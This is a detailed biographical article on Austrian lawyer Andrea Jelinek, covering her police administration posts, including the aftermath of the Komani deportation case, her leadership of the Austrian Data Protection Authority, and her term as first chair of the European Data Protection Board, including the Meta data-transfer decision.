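# Andrea Jelinek: from the Vienna police administration to first chair of the European Data Protection Board

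## Who is Andrea Jelinek, and how did a lawyer come to run police offices in Vienna?

Andrea Jelinek (born 1961) is an Austrian lawyer who led her country's data protection authority and was the first chair of the European Data Protection Board. Before that she spent two decades in the Interior Ministry and the Vienna police administration. She joined the ministry's legal department in 1993 and took over a district office of the Vienna police in 2003. For just over eight months in 2010 and 2011 she ran the city's aliens police (Fremdenpolizei), which enforced residence and deportation law. In January 2014 she became head of the new Austrian Data Protection Authority (Datenschutzbehörde), where she stayed until she retired in 2023. Alongside that post she chaired the Article 29 Working Party from February 2018 and the Board from 25 May 2018 to 25 May 2023.

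Each EU country has an independent public body, called a data protection authority, that enforces the law on the use of personal data, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Until that day, the national authorities met in an advisory group called the Article 29 Working Party. The European Data Protection Board (the Board) then replaced it. The Board is an EU body made up of the national authorities, and it can also settle disputes between them. According to The Sedona Conference's *Dr. Andrea Jelinek*, its general task is to help the authorities cooperate and apply the rules consistently.

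Before 2014, Jelinek worked in human rights, police powers and the law on foreigners, and none of her jobs focused on data protection.

### Studies, first jobs and the Interior Ministry

Jelinek taught English, French, Latin and German while she studied law from 1979 to 1984. According to her official curriculum vitae, the European Data Protection Board's *Dr. Andrea Jelinek*, she worked from 1983 to 1987 in central services and as a consultant at the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the public body that pays for basic research. The same entry lists private-sector work in public relations and sales management. She was still a student when she started at the fund, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Andrea Jelinek*, and she holds a doctorate in law.

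In 1988 she became a trainee lawyer, which in Austria is a law graduate working in a firm before admission to the bar. She left in October 1991 and went into administration, first spending fourteen months as a legal officer at the General Secretariat of the Austrian Rectors' Conference, the association of university heads.

In January 1993 she moved to the legal and legislative department of the Federal Ministry of the Interior, which is in charge of the police, and from 1998 she headed a unit there. She specialised in the European Convention on Human Rights, constitutional law, the law on police powers, and aliens and asylum law. These subjects are connected because the Convention has the rank of constitutional law in Austria, so the ministry must be able to show that its officers' powers to detain and deport people comply with it. European Forum Alpbach's *Mag. Dr. Andrea JELINEK* also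 lists her as an Austrian ad hoc judge at the European Court of Human Rights, a substitute who sits when a country's regular judge cannot.

The Board published Jelinek's official CV in several languages, and the date she left the ministry differs between versions. In the English version, the ministry job runs until November 2013, and her second spell at the district police office begins in January 2011. Taken literally, these dates would mean that she kept her ministry post for ten years alongside her police posts, and that she ran two police offices at once for about six months. The Hungarian *Dr. Andrea Jelinek* has the same two dates. In the Slovenian *Dr. Andrea Jelinek*, the ministry job ends in November 2003, but the January 2011 date is unchanged.

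A speaker page from a festival in Graz, Elevate's *Andrea Jelinek* (2018), helps settle the matter. Its English is so garbled that it puts her in charge of the data protection authority in 2003, but it gives her police dates to the day. She ran the district office from 1 December 2003 to 15 October 2010, started at the aliens police on 18 October 2010, and ran the district office again from 1 July 2011 to 31 December 2013. On these dates no two jobs overlap, and the only gap is a weekend. They also fit the official CV's entry for the aliens police, which ends in June 2011. November 2003 and July 2011 are therefore the dates to use. A single mistyped digit would explain each error.

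### The commissariat in the third district

In December 2003, Jelinek took over the police commissariat of Vienna's third district, Landstraße. A commissariat is a district office that handles the legal and administrative work of the Vienna police, while the uniformed force has its own command. Later reports in the Vienna police magazine describe how this worked in other districts. In Favoriten, a Hofrat (a senior civil-service title) led the commissariat and a colonel led the city police command, according to Polizei (2019). Polizei (2020) reported that the office staff of the Floridsdorf commissariat spent much of their time with difficult members of the public, and that other staff enforced penalties. Austrian police authorities can themselves fine people for administrative offences, which is one reason they need lawyers.

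Jelinek could run a police office without becoming a police officer because the post required someone who could apply police and administrative law, and she had worked on that law at the ministry for almost eleven years. In 2003 she became responsible for a district office whose decisions directly affected the people who lived there.

She was also the first woman in Vienna to head a commissariat, according to a speaker biography from Privacy Conference 2018. She stayed for nearly seven years, until the head of the aliens police lost his job over a deportation case.

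### The Komani case

In the early hours of 6 October 2010, police raided the Freunde Schützen Haus, a shelter in Vienna for families facing deportation. They took a father and his eight-year-old twin daughters to a detention centre and put them on a flight to Pristina, Kosovo. The girls had grown up in Austria. Wolf (2010) reported in *Immigration’s Uncivil Law* that their mother was in hospital with severe psychological problems and that the authorities had not yet decided on her asylum application. Landsgesell wrote in *Apparat mit Schwachstellen* that six armed, uniformed officers led the family away and did not let the girls take their toys.

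Footage then appeared showing policemen with machine guns outside the children's room. Child protection services, human rights groups and the major churches protested. In the town of Steyr, 1,600 people marched, and a petition against putting children in prison gathered 110,000 signatures within a few weeks, according to SOS Mitmensch's *Unpopuläre Härte*.

The Menschenrechtsbeirat, a human rights advisory council attached to the Interior Ministry, raised a more technical objection. Its commissions visited police stations and detention centres, and one of them filed an urgent report on the Komani family after a visit to the detention centre on Rossauer Lände. The Menschenrechtsbeirat (2010) was concerned that the officers carried on after learning during the arrest that the mother was a hospital patient, which they could have verified. It thought this might conflict with Article 8 of the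 Convention, which protects private and family life, and recommended that police check at every stage of a deportation whether human rights grounds for stopping had emerged.

The commission was blunter. According to the Menschenrechtsbeirat (2011), it held that none of the public interests listed in Article 8 could justify separating such young children from a sick mother indefinitely. In June 2010 another commission had reported on a similar case in Vienna, in which the authorities meant to deport a Georgian family without their fifteen-year-old son, who had run away during the arrest.

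Interior Minister Maria Fekter, of the conservative Austrian People's Party, at first defended the operation, insisting days before the Vienna municipal election of 10 October that it was lawful. Her party lost heavily. Fekter then conceded in an interview with the magazine *News* that the procedure had not been ideal and that family deportations needed more sensitivity. She removed Stefan Stortecky, the head of the aliens police. Wolf reported that many regarded him as a scapegoat for her policy.

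Jelinek temporarily took his place on 18 October, twelve days after the deportation. Wolf describes Stortecky as head of the Austrian aliens police, but the official CV shows that Jelinek's post was at the aliens police office of the Vienna police directorate. She was therefore in charge only in Vienna, and the ministry set the rules for family deportations by decree. She may have been chosen because she knew aliens, asylum and human rights law from the ministry and had already headed a Vienna police office for seven years, a combination that would have been rare.

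In an interview with the Viennese weekly *Falter*, Jelinek acknowledged that her office needed a better communication strategy and more dialogue with NGOs. She also promised more sensitivity and more respect for children's rights. Wolf counts her among those who wanted to keep children out of police detention centres altogether.

On 21 October, three days after Jelinek started as chief, the father and the twins landed in Vienna with humanitarian visas. The evidence suggests that the minister, Fekter, was responsible for their return rather than Jelinek. According to SOS Mitmensch, Fekter let the family back in because public pressure left her little choice. The aliens police also did not normally have the authority to grant humanitarian residence. As Landsgesell explains, provincial governors were the first-instance authority for residence permits.

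### What changed by June 2011

The clearest change was in where families waited for deportation. Since autumn 2009 the detention centre on Rossauer Lände had had a family unit, which was often closed for lack of staff. On 29 October 2010 the ministry issued a decree with a six-point programme for deporting families with children, and under it the authorities stopped holding families in police detention centres, even briefly. The family unit closed, and the ministry replaced it with a separate building in Vienna's Zinnergasse. The building had twelve flats of 54 square metres, each with a kitchenette, a bathroom and two bedrooms. Families could move about on their floors but could not leave. The windows had no bars but only tilted open. Stays were to last one or two days at most.

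The same programme required specially trained officers, normally in plain clothes, and medical or psychological support for them during the operation. All this matches what Jelinek had promised in *Falter*. But the Menschenrechtsbeirat attributed the programme to Fekter, and a decree from the minister would have bound whoever ran the Vienna office. It remains unclear what, if anything, Jelinek contributed.

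One case comes closer to a test of her own office. In March 2011 the monitoring commissions reported on a family at the Freunde Schützen Haus, the shelter from which police had taken the Komanis. A mother and her fourteen-year-old son had gone into a Vienna psychiatric hospital before their planned deportation. This time the authorities eventually called the deportation off. The commission that had raised the alarm over the Komanis also knew of no recent case of police deporting children separately from their relatives. This is the best evidence that Vienna practice had moved in the direction Jelinek promised, but it is one case, and the Menschenrechtsbeirat did not record who decided to cancel the deportation.

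The authorities continued to arrest families in the early morning. They argued that parents sometimes entered psychiatric care, or family members went into hiding, to stop a deportation, and that an early arrest made it more likely that the whole family would be there. Several youth welfare services and the social workers' professional association refused to take part in family deportations, although the new decree provided for it. In its 2011 report, the Menschenrechtsbeirat noted recent progress and some setbacks in the handling of these cases, but still asked the ministry to postpone any deportation that would separate a child from its family.

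The evidence on communication is weaker still, and some of it comes from the joint report for 2010 by the commissions of the Menschenrechtsbeirat. At the start of that year, well before Jelinek took charge, detainees at the Hernalser Gürtel detention centre in Vienna had complained that they saw their aliens police case officer once and could not get another appointment. In the last quarter, when she was in charge for all but the first weeks, the commission there still found detainees extremely badly informed about their own cases. It laid much of the blame on the return counselling service, which the aliens police did not run. A step towards the dialogue with NGOs that Jelinek had called for came from the ministry, which set up its own enquiry office where NGOs and affected families could ask about deportations.

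Landsgesell reviewed the reforms after Fekter had left the Interior Ministry and found that the visible changes were in place. There was family accommodation, and officers came at least partly in plain clothes. Christoph Riedl, who ran the refugee service of the Protestant charity Diakonie, told Landsgesell that he saw a real effort to be more sensitive, but he did not believe that the authorities were deporting fewer families.

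Jelinek had left the field by then. She returned to the commissariat in the third district on 1 July 2011 and ran it until 31 December 2013, the day before she took over the Austrian Data Protection Authority.

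## What did she do as head of the Austrian Data Protection Authority?

Jelinek's new authority replaced the Data Protection Commission (Datenschutzkommission), a panel of six part-time members. In October 2012 the EU Court of Justice had ruled that Austrian law did not make this panel independent enough. That ruling changed how Austria organised its data protection supervision, but a separate reform of the administrative courts ended the panel.

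### Why Austria replaced the old panel

The European Commission first complained formally in July 2005 that the Datenschutzkommission lacked the complete independence that EU law required, and it sued Austria in December 2010. Austria replied that its law already freed the members from all instructions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (case C-614/10, 2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this freedom was essential but not sufficient. A supervisory authority also had to be free of indirect influence on its decisions.

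The judges objected to three arrangements. The managing member, who ran the panel's daily business, was a federal official whose superior elsewhere in the civil service could evaluate them for promotion, which the judges thought might lead to "prior compliance". The panel's office belonged to the Federal Chancellery and was staffed by Chancellery officials. Finally, the Federal Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all of the panel's work, according to the operative part as reproduced in FRA's *CJEU*. The panel was supposed to supervise the Chancellery too, so each arrangement gave a body under its supervision some influence over it.

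The judges did not find that any chancellor had interfered. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions and had supported the lawsuit, noted in its *Commission v. Austria* (2012) that the Court had not commented on the panel's activities themselves.

Austria corrected the three defects before Jelinek arrived. Under an amendment in force from 1 May 2013, the Datenschutzkommission became the employer of its own staff, who now took instructions only from its chair. The chair also replaced the Chancellery as supervisor of the managing member. The Chancellor kept a right to information, but only where it did not conflict with the panel's independence. In its last report, the panel complained that it had received no extra resources for the separation and still depended on the Chancellery for personnel administration and infrastructure.

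By then the legislature had decided to abolish the panel, one of about 120 authorities that the administrative court reform of 2012 dissolved at the end of 2013. The panel had argued against this for years. It estimated that formal decisions on complaints took up at most a quarter of its work, and that the new courts could take on at most a tenth of the total. Since EU law required a supervisory authority, Austria would have to create a new one for the remaining work, and the panel could not see how that would save money.

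The legislature went ahead, but the new authority kept the old panel's tasks, powers, pending cases and staff. The 2014 reform also replaced the managing member with a head who has no superior in the civil service. The responsible minister can still ask the head for information, within the limit the 2013 amendment set for the Chancellor.

### One head in place of six members

The Federal President appoints the head for five years on the government's proposal and can reappoint them. Under the version of the law in force since 25 May 2018, reproduced in JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 20 DSG Leiter der Datenschutzbehörde*, the government must first advertise the post. Candidates need a law degree, at least five years of legal work, relevant professional experience and an excellent knowledge of data protection law, EU law and fundamental rights. Ministers, members of parliament and certain other office-holders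 cannot take the post until two years after leaving office.

The President can also remove the head on the government's proposal. The Austrian provision lists no grounds for removal, but the GDPR allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when the person no longer meets the conditions for the job.

As the authority's sole head, Jelinek could decide without a vote. In complaint cases, she took the decision herself, or her deputy or another authorised official took it in her name, subject to any instructions she gave. Every decision of the authority was therefore legally her responsibility, though she did not necessarily draft it or handle the case. Her deputy for the whole period was Matthias Schmidl, also a lawyer, whom the President appointed on the same day as her.

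The reform also let both sides in a complaint appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, where one professional judge sits with two lay judges, one from the employers' side and one from the employees'. They can also go there if the authority fails to act. Eva Souhrada-Kirchmayer, the last managing member of the Datenschutzkommission, became one of the court's first judges when the panel closed, according to a note to her *Neues im Datenschutz* (2014).

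### From the register to the GDPR

Jelinek took over an authority with limited powers over companies. It could decide a formal complaint against a private company only if the company had refused people access to their own data. In other disputes, it could mediate and publish recommendations through what Austrian law called the control and ombudsman procedure. It could not impose GDPR-style fines.

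Much of the work was keeping a public register of data systems. Organisations generally had to report a system, such as video surveillance, before they switched it on, and the authority had inherited a backlog of these reports. In her preface to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbericht 2014* (2015), Jelinek wrote that the authority had reorganised itself during the year and cleared most of the backlog. The statistics support this. The authority registered 6,917 data systems in 2014, up from 5,040 in 2013. It also refused 263 reports, up from 4, and discontinued 1,331 cases, up from 630. Automation helped too, as the share of reports registered automatically grew from about 26% to about 48%.

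There were 224 formal complaints in both 2013 and 2014, but the authority closed 220 in 2014, compared with 107 the year before. It also answered twice as many legal enquiries from the public. These are good results for a first year with 25 staff, although the figures do not show how much was due to Jelinek and how much to her deputy and the officials she inherited.

The authority's job changed when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. The register closed, and the authority could now decide complaints about all data protection rights against companies as well as public bodies. It still had no power over parliament, the courts in their judicial work, or media reporting. It could order an organisation to stop a violation and impose heavy fines. Jelinek also chaired the Board from that day, so she held a second office in Brussels during the national authority's busiest years.

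### Her second term

Her first term ran until the end of 2018. The government advertised the post on 19 October and closed applications on 9 November. On 12 December, Justice Minister Josef Moser asked the cabinet to propose her again. In BMVRDJ's *Vortrag an den Ministerrat* (2018), he wrote that she had proved herself outstandingly, singling out the changeover from a panel to a single-headed authority and the introduction of the GDPR. He also praised her leadership of her staff and the plan for the authority's future she had presented with her application. The President reappointed her and Schmidl on 20 December.

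The paper is weak evidence of how well Jelinek did, because a minister proposing a reappointment has reason to praise the candidate. It is more useful as evidence of who did the work. Moser credited Schmidl with a leading part in both reforms and quoted Jelinek, who called her deputy "of inestimable value" and said he had initiated many of the authority's ideas and organisational measures.

### Staff and complaints

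The annual reports for 2014, 2018 and 2022 allow a rough comparison of the workload. The 2018 figures come from the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbericht 2018* (2019) and the 2022 figures from its *Datenschutzbericht 2022* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including part-time staff and interns | 25 | 34 | 60 |
| Individual complaints received | 224 | 1,036 | 1,915 |
| Individual complaints closed | 220 | 509 | 6,517 |
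| Requests under the ombudsman procedure | 399 | 123 (until 24 May) | none |
| Cross-border complaints received | none listed | 583 (from 25 May) | 610 |

The first complaint row overstates the growth, because the GDPR replaced the ombudsman procedure and many disputes once handled that way became formal complaints. Across all three kinds of incoming case, the authority received about 25 cases per employee in 2014, 51 in 2018 and 42 in 2022. The load per employee had roughly doubled by 2018, and later hiring offset only part of the increase.

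25 May was a quiet day at the office, according to a newsletter from the Datenschutzbehörde (2018). Within months, however, the authority had received more than 750 complaints, compared with 489 complaints and ombudsman requests in all of 2017.

Jelinek said openly that her authority was understaffed. In the preface to the 2018 report, she acknowledged six additional posts for graduates and two for legal interns, but wrote that they did not keep pace with a threefold rise in complaints. She had already applied for more. A year later, in the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbericht 2019* (2020), she wrote that the authority had received no further graduate posts in 2019 and that the equivalent of 33.9 full-time staff could not keep up. She had renewed the application and raised the matter in person with successive ministers. Both times she reminded the state that Article 52 of the GDPR obliges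 it to give the authority the staff it needs.

The authority eventually got more staff. A government speaker told the upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat (2022), that it had received seven extra posts and more money the year before. In the lower house, the Nationalrat (2023), the justice minister, Alma Zadić, called its total of 60 staff a record. Ten of the 60 were interns, and the others made up the equivalent of 49.2 full-time posts. After two years of requests for more staff, the authority thanked Zadić for its resources in its 2022 report.

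Some of the new staff immediately had to deal with a surge of complaints. From late 2021, 4,890 people complained about personalised letters from public bodies about Covid-19 vaccination. The authority grouped the cases and closed most of them during 2022, so it settled more than three times as many complaints that year as it received.

### Austrian Post and its political profiles

Besides delivering letters, Austrian Post trades in addresses for advertising. In January 2019 journalists revealed that it had also been estimating people's political leanings and selling the results. The authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. It held that an estimate of someone's party preference is information about political opinions, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. It also held that the company had no right to produce such estimates without consent, and ordered it to stop and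 to delete the data.

In October 2019 the authority added a fine of 18 million euros. The fine also covered the company's use in direct marketing of information on how often people received parcels and moved house.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the fine in November 2020 because the data protection authority had not named a person whose conduct it attributed to the company. Austrian case law at the time required this before an authority could punish a company. The court did not annul the fine on the grounds that the political profiles were lawful.

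The EU Court of Justice later rejected that requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a German case decided on 5 December 2023. It ruled that an authority can fine a company directly without first identifying a responsible individual, provided that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Austrian authority and the Federal Administrative Court had suspended all their penalty cases against companies to wait for this judgment, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbericht 2023* (2024). The judgment confirmed the authority's 2019 position on this point of law, after Jelinek had retired.

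### The employment service's scores

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, had developed a program that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work. It used data such as age, sex, education, health restrictions and previous employment, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. The AMS planned to use the groups to help decide what support to offer, and to give the most expensive help mainly to the middle group.

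Here too the authority acted on its own initiative. In August 2020 it found that the scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and that the law on the employment service did not provide a sufficient basis for it. It was not convinced that advisers would remain free to depart from the score in practice. It therefore prohibited the AMS from using the system from 1 January 2021 unless a proper legal basis existed by then, but did not impose a fine.

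The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It considered the existing law sufficient and accepted that the advisers, not the program, made the final decisions. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. A score can count as an automated decision if its users rely on it heavily, so the lower court had to examine how much the advisers' decisions would depend on the program. The ruling supported the authority's main concern but did not restore its ban.

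### Google Analytics

The third case began with a complaint from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American intelligence services had too much access to it. The next month noyb filed 101 model complaints against websites across Europe that still sent data to Google or Facebook. One of these was about an Austrian health website that used Google Analytics, a tool that measures how visitors use a site.

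In a decision that noyb published in January 2022, the authority found that the website had sent identifiers, internet addresses and browser data to Google in the United States without adequate protection. Google's standard contract and additional safeguards did not rule out access by American intelligence services. noyb's *Jahresbericht* (2023) describes the decision as a finding that continued use of Google Analytics was unlawful.

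The decision itself covered only one website and one configuration of the tool. The authority rejected the complaint against Google because the transfer rules bind the party that exports the data, not the recipient. It did not fine the website's operator. A German company had since taken over the site, so the authority left any order about future use to its German counterpart.

The Federal Administrative Court upheld the finding against the website in 2023. That July, the European Commission approved a new arrangement for data transfers to certified American companies, which changed the legal position for later use of the tool.

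### Mild penalties, lost appeals and slow procedures

The authority was cautious with fines at first. Of the 92 penalty cases it closed between May and December 2018, it dropped 83, issued a reprimand in four and imposed a penalty in five. Under Austrian law, it was to rely on reprimands, particularly for first violations, and many organisations were still learning the new rules. The sums later grew. In a Bundesrat debate, a Freedom Party speaker put the total for 2021 at 36 fines worth 24.7 million euros. That total covers fines imposed, and a large fine could still be overturned on appeal, as had already happened in the Austrian Post case.

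In the vaccination complaints from Vorarlberg, the authority had treated the office of the state government as responsible for the letters. A hearing showed that the state's health minister had taken an active part in the decision to send them. The Federal Administrative Court concluded in January 2023 that the authority had pursued the wrong party, and the Supreme Administrative Court agreed in June. In the Tyrolean cases, the lower court upheld the authority, but the Supreme Administrative Court had doubts and referred the question to the EU Court. Bundling the complaints had helped the authority close a large number of cases quickly in 2022, but it also meant that one possible mistake affected many decisions. Schmidl expected that his staff would have to repeat most of these cases.

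The authority drew few formal complaints about delay relative to the thousands of cases it handled. In 2023 the Austrian ombudsman board asked it to respond to 21 complaints, mostly about the length of its procedures, but two people had filed 18 of them. Parties brought 37 court cases against the authority in 2022 for failing to act, and 34 in 2023. The court figures leave out the many people who wait too long but never go to court.

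The authority attributed its delays to a lack of staff, as Jelinek had done since 2019. Schmidl found that even after the expansion, each lawyer was handling an average of 108 cases in December 2023, which made it hard to finish them on time. In May 2023, in one of her last documented acts as head, Jelinek appointed the heads of five new departments based on a selection committee's ranking. They were the first middle managers in an office of about 60 people.

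## How did she become the Board's first chair, and what power did that give her?

On 7 February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party elected Jelinek its chair at a plenary session in Brussels. Her rival was Ventsislav Karadjov of Bulgaria, who became one of her deputies that May.

### Two elections in four months

Her predecessor, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin of France, had led the group for four years. In that time it held 20 plenary sessions, adopted 22 opinions and ran six joint investigations into companies including Google, Facebook and Uber, Fontana reported in *Andrea Jelinek takes over from Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin*. It had also planned twelve guidelines on the GDPR, and only two still had to go to public consultation.

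Jelinek told the press that her programme was to be "the defender of data protection" and to make people more aware of this fundamental right. She had little time to do this as head of the Working Party, which had less than four months left. Fontana already expected her to lead the new Board, but its members still had to vote.

The authorities met on 24 May to prepare the new European Data Protection Board (EDPB), with Jelinek presiding. According to the minutes (EDPB, 2018), the Austrian authority, as rapporteur, presented the draft rules of procedure to the others. The European Commission questioned whether the rules were based on a lawful reading of Article 65(2) of the GDPR, which sets the deadline and majority for settling disputes between authorities. The members adopted the rules unanimously the next day.

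On 25 May they also elected Jelinek chair, unanimously and by acclamation. Karadjov and Willem Debeuckelaere of Belgium became her deputies. The Board then endorsed 16 guidelines and other documents that the Working Party had written on the GDPR, so companies did not have to wait for new guidance.

### What the chair could decide

A month before the vote, Bloomberg's *Facebook's Tormentor Has Local Rival in EU's New Privacy Chief* said Jelinek was about to become the EU's "most powerful data-protection official". Another Bloomberg story, published in the South China Morning Post as *GDPR is here*, put her "in charge of policing" the new law. Both descriptions credit the chair with powers that belong to the national authorities.

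Under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the Board consists of the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The European Commission attends without a vote. The members elect a chair and two deputies from among themselves for five years, renewable once. The chair represents the Board, convenes its meetings, prepares the agenda and makes sure the Board does its work on time. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the chair has one vote, like every other member.

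She also directs the Board's secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor provides the staff, but they take instructions on Board work only from the chair. Because they help draft the Board's opinions and dispute decisions, she can influence a text before the members vote on it. She can also ask the Board for an opinion on any question that affects more than one country. If a national authority then refuses to follow certain opinions, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision.

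The chair cannot investigate a company, fine it or overrule a national authority. Only the national authorities can impose fines, of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual sales. Jelinek had that power as head of the Austrian authority, but it did not extend to a company such as Meta, whose main EU establishment is in Ireland.

Helen Dixon, the head of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, had a better claim to Bloomberg's title. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland. Her office had received 1,496 valid cross-border complaints since May 2018 and was the lead authority in 1,293 of them, according to its *Cross-Border Complaint Stats to April 2023* (2023). Dixon could open an investigation into any of these companies and propose a penalty. The Board could overrule her, but normally only with a two-thirds majority.

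### How a dispute reaches the Board

The GDPR gives each cross-border case to one lead authority, normally that of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This is the one-stop-shop. The company deals with a single authority, and people elsewhere can still complain to their own. The EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ* (2020) and the GDPR itself set out the procedure:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
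2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none does, they are all bound by the draft and the lead authority adopts it.
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65.
5. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority. The chair can extend this by a month if the case is complex.
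6. If the Board still has no decision, it has two more weeks to reach one by simple majority. Only then, if the members are evenly split, does the chair's vote decide.
7. The chair notifies the authorities of the result. The lead authority has one month to adopt a final decision based on it, which it addresses to the company.

The Board rules only on the points raised in the objections, so the rest of the lead authority's draft stands. It also settles disputes over which authority should lead a case. An authority that disagrees with a binding decision can challenge it before the EU Court of Justice within two months.

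### The Meta data-transfer case

The last dispute of Jelinek's term led to what was then the largest fine under the GDPR. It concerned Facebook, which Meta runs in Europe through a Dublin company. Meta continued to send its users' data to the United States after the July 2020 court ruling that also prompted the Google Analytics complaint. It did so under standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the European Commission.

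The Irish authority opened an inquiry on 28 August 2020. Meta challenged it in the Irish courts and lost, but the litigation delayed the inquiry until May 2021. On 6 July 2022 the Irish authority sent its draft decision to the other authorities. It found that American law did not protect Europeans' data adequately and that Meta's additional safeguards did not make up for this. It proposed suspending the transfers but not fining the company.

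None of the other authorities disputed the infringement or the suspension. Four of the 47 objected to the lack of a fine, according to the Data Protection Commission (2023). The objections came from Germany, Spain, France and Jelinek's own authority in Austria. Germany and France also wanted an order covering the data that Meta had already transferred. The Irish authority considered any measure beyond the suspension disproportionate and referred the dispute to the Board on 19 January 2023.

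The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023) shows what Jelinek did as chair. Her secretariat checked the file on her behalf and asked Ireland for more documents, which arrived on 10 February, and the file was declared complete on 13 February. The one-month deadline starts only at that point under the Board's rules of procedure, whereas the GDPR counts from the referral. The Commission may have been questioning this interpretation in 2018. Jelinek then extended the deadline by a month because the case was complex.

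The Board decided on 13 April, exactly two months after the file was complete. Because it met the extended deadline, it needed a two-thirds majority, and Jelinek's casting vote did not apply.

The Board ruled that Ireland's decision not to fine Meta did not comply with the GDPR. It considered the infringement very serious because it affected a very large number of people, had lasted a long time and was still going on. It also found that Meta acted with at least the highest degree of negligence. Ireland therefore had to impose a fine and start its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, which depended on the worldwide turnover of the whole Meta group.

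The Board also told Ireland to order Meta to stop, within six months, unlawfully processing the transferred data in the United States, including storing it. Meta argued that this amounted to an order to delete the data, because it could not separate its European users' data from the rest of the network. The Board replied that Meta could choose how to comply, and that if it had to delete everything, that would be because of how it had built its service.

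On 12 May the Irish authority adopted its final decision, fining Meta €1.2 billion and giving it five months to suspend further transfers. The Board had required a fine and limited the starting point for calculating it, but Ireland set the amount. The previous record was Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon in 2021, according to Mind.ua's *Meta faces a record fine of over $3 billion*.

Jelinek signed the Board's decision, although her data protection authority was one of the four that had objected. The GDPR does not bar the parties to a dispute from voting on it. In the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), she called the fine "a strong signal to organisations that serious infringements have far-reaching consequences". Meta said it would appeal.

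### Her approach to enforcement

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Jelinek told reporters that the authorities would issue warnings or reprimands where there was reason to, and that "if we have reasons to fine, we are going to fine". When asked, she accepted that some regulators had been more lenient than others in the past but said that this should not continue. She had told Bloomberg in April that companies had had more than two years to prepare.

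She was more conciliatory on 25 May, the day she became chair of the Board. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Board is not a penalty machine, says its chair* reported that she was trying to ease worries about the new law. In her official statement, included in CNPD's *First plenary meeting of the EDPB* (2018), she regretted that the public debate had often focused on high fines. She argued that companies would benefit too, because one set of rules would make operating across the EU easier.

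These positions are compatible, since she presented fines as one tool among several. She explained her approach most fully that spring in Washington, where Julie Brill, a Microsoft executive and former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, interviewed her on stage at a conference of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Bracy reports in *New WP29 chair talks enforcement, role of the DPO* that Jelinek promised authorities would talk to companies and would not simply turn up at their offices.

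Much of that contact would go through data protection officers, the employees or advisers who monitor an organisation's compliance and deal with the authority. Jelinek compared them to translators and said it helped to know them personally. But she insisted they would not be to blame for a violation. "It's the responsibility of management," she said, adding that the authorities would act against the company.

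When Brill asked for more guidance, Jelinek answered that regulators had their own tasks and that companies should not expect them to do the companies' work. But she recommended that companies rehearse a data breach in advance, because they would have only 72 hours to report a real one.

Her Austrian office had already tried something similar, inviting the Hungarian and Luxembourg authorities to run mock one-stop-shop cases in which teams in separate rooms played different roles. When Brill asked whether the system had worked, Jelinek joked that, like a company, she would not tell the outside world, but said she hoped the one-stop-shop would not turn out to be a "paper tiger". Luxembourg was a useful choice because its authority later handled the Amazon case.

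After the GDPR came into force, Jelinek confirmed in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised by the IAPP, that 24 of the first cross-border complaints were under investigation. They were mostly about forced consent, where a service makes people agree to the use of their data before they can use it. She also hoped that more companies would move away from targeted advertising.

In an interview with Statieva (2019), *EDPB Chair Andrea Jelinek calls for more global convergence on data protection*, Jelinek warned that a few large companies were accumulating so much data that they could threaten both privacy and consumers' freedom of choice. She said data protection authorities could help competition regulators assess what a company's market power meant for privacy. She thought closer cooperation "could sometimes be necessary" but saw no need for a single technology regulator.

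### The numbers, and the slow cases

In the same interview, about 15 months after the GDPR took effect, Jelinek said the Board's register listed 517 cross-border cases. They had led to 260 one-stop-shop procedures, 25 of which had reached a final outcome. Many people were still waiting for the first major fines.

Data protection authorities took two final one-stop-shop decisions in 2018 and 330 in 2022, according to *GDPR at 10*. By May 2023, when Jelinek's term ended, they had taken more than 700, according to the European Commission's *Statement ahead of the 5th anniversary of the General Data Protection Regulation*. By then there had also been more than 2,000 cross-border cases and over €2.5 billion in fines, as Seynaeve reported in *Five years after its implementation in EU, GDPR is still encountering difficulties*. The fines include those from cases that did not go through the Board.

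By December 2023 the Board had adopted eleven binding decisions (EDPB, 2023), nine of them before Jelinek left (EDPB, 2024). The authorities therefore settled the vast majority of their cases without a ruling from the Board. Some of the disputes that did reach it were very large. In December 2022, for example, it ruled on two cases about the legal basis for Meta's use of personal data, in which authorities from ten countries had objected to the Irish draft decisions. Ireland then fined the company €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram (EDPB, *Facebook and Instagram decisions*).

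Critics argued that the number of decisions mattered less than how long it took to deal with the largest companies. Some of the criticism concerned Luxembourg, Amazon's European base, but most was about Ireland. MLex's *The GDPR at five* described complaints about slow decisions, an opaque process and a weak enforcement record. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, objected that 83% of the cross-border complaints in Ireland ended in an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*.

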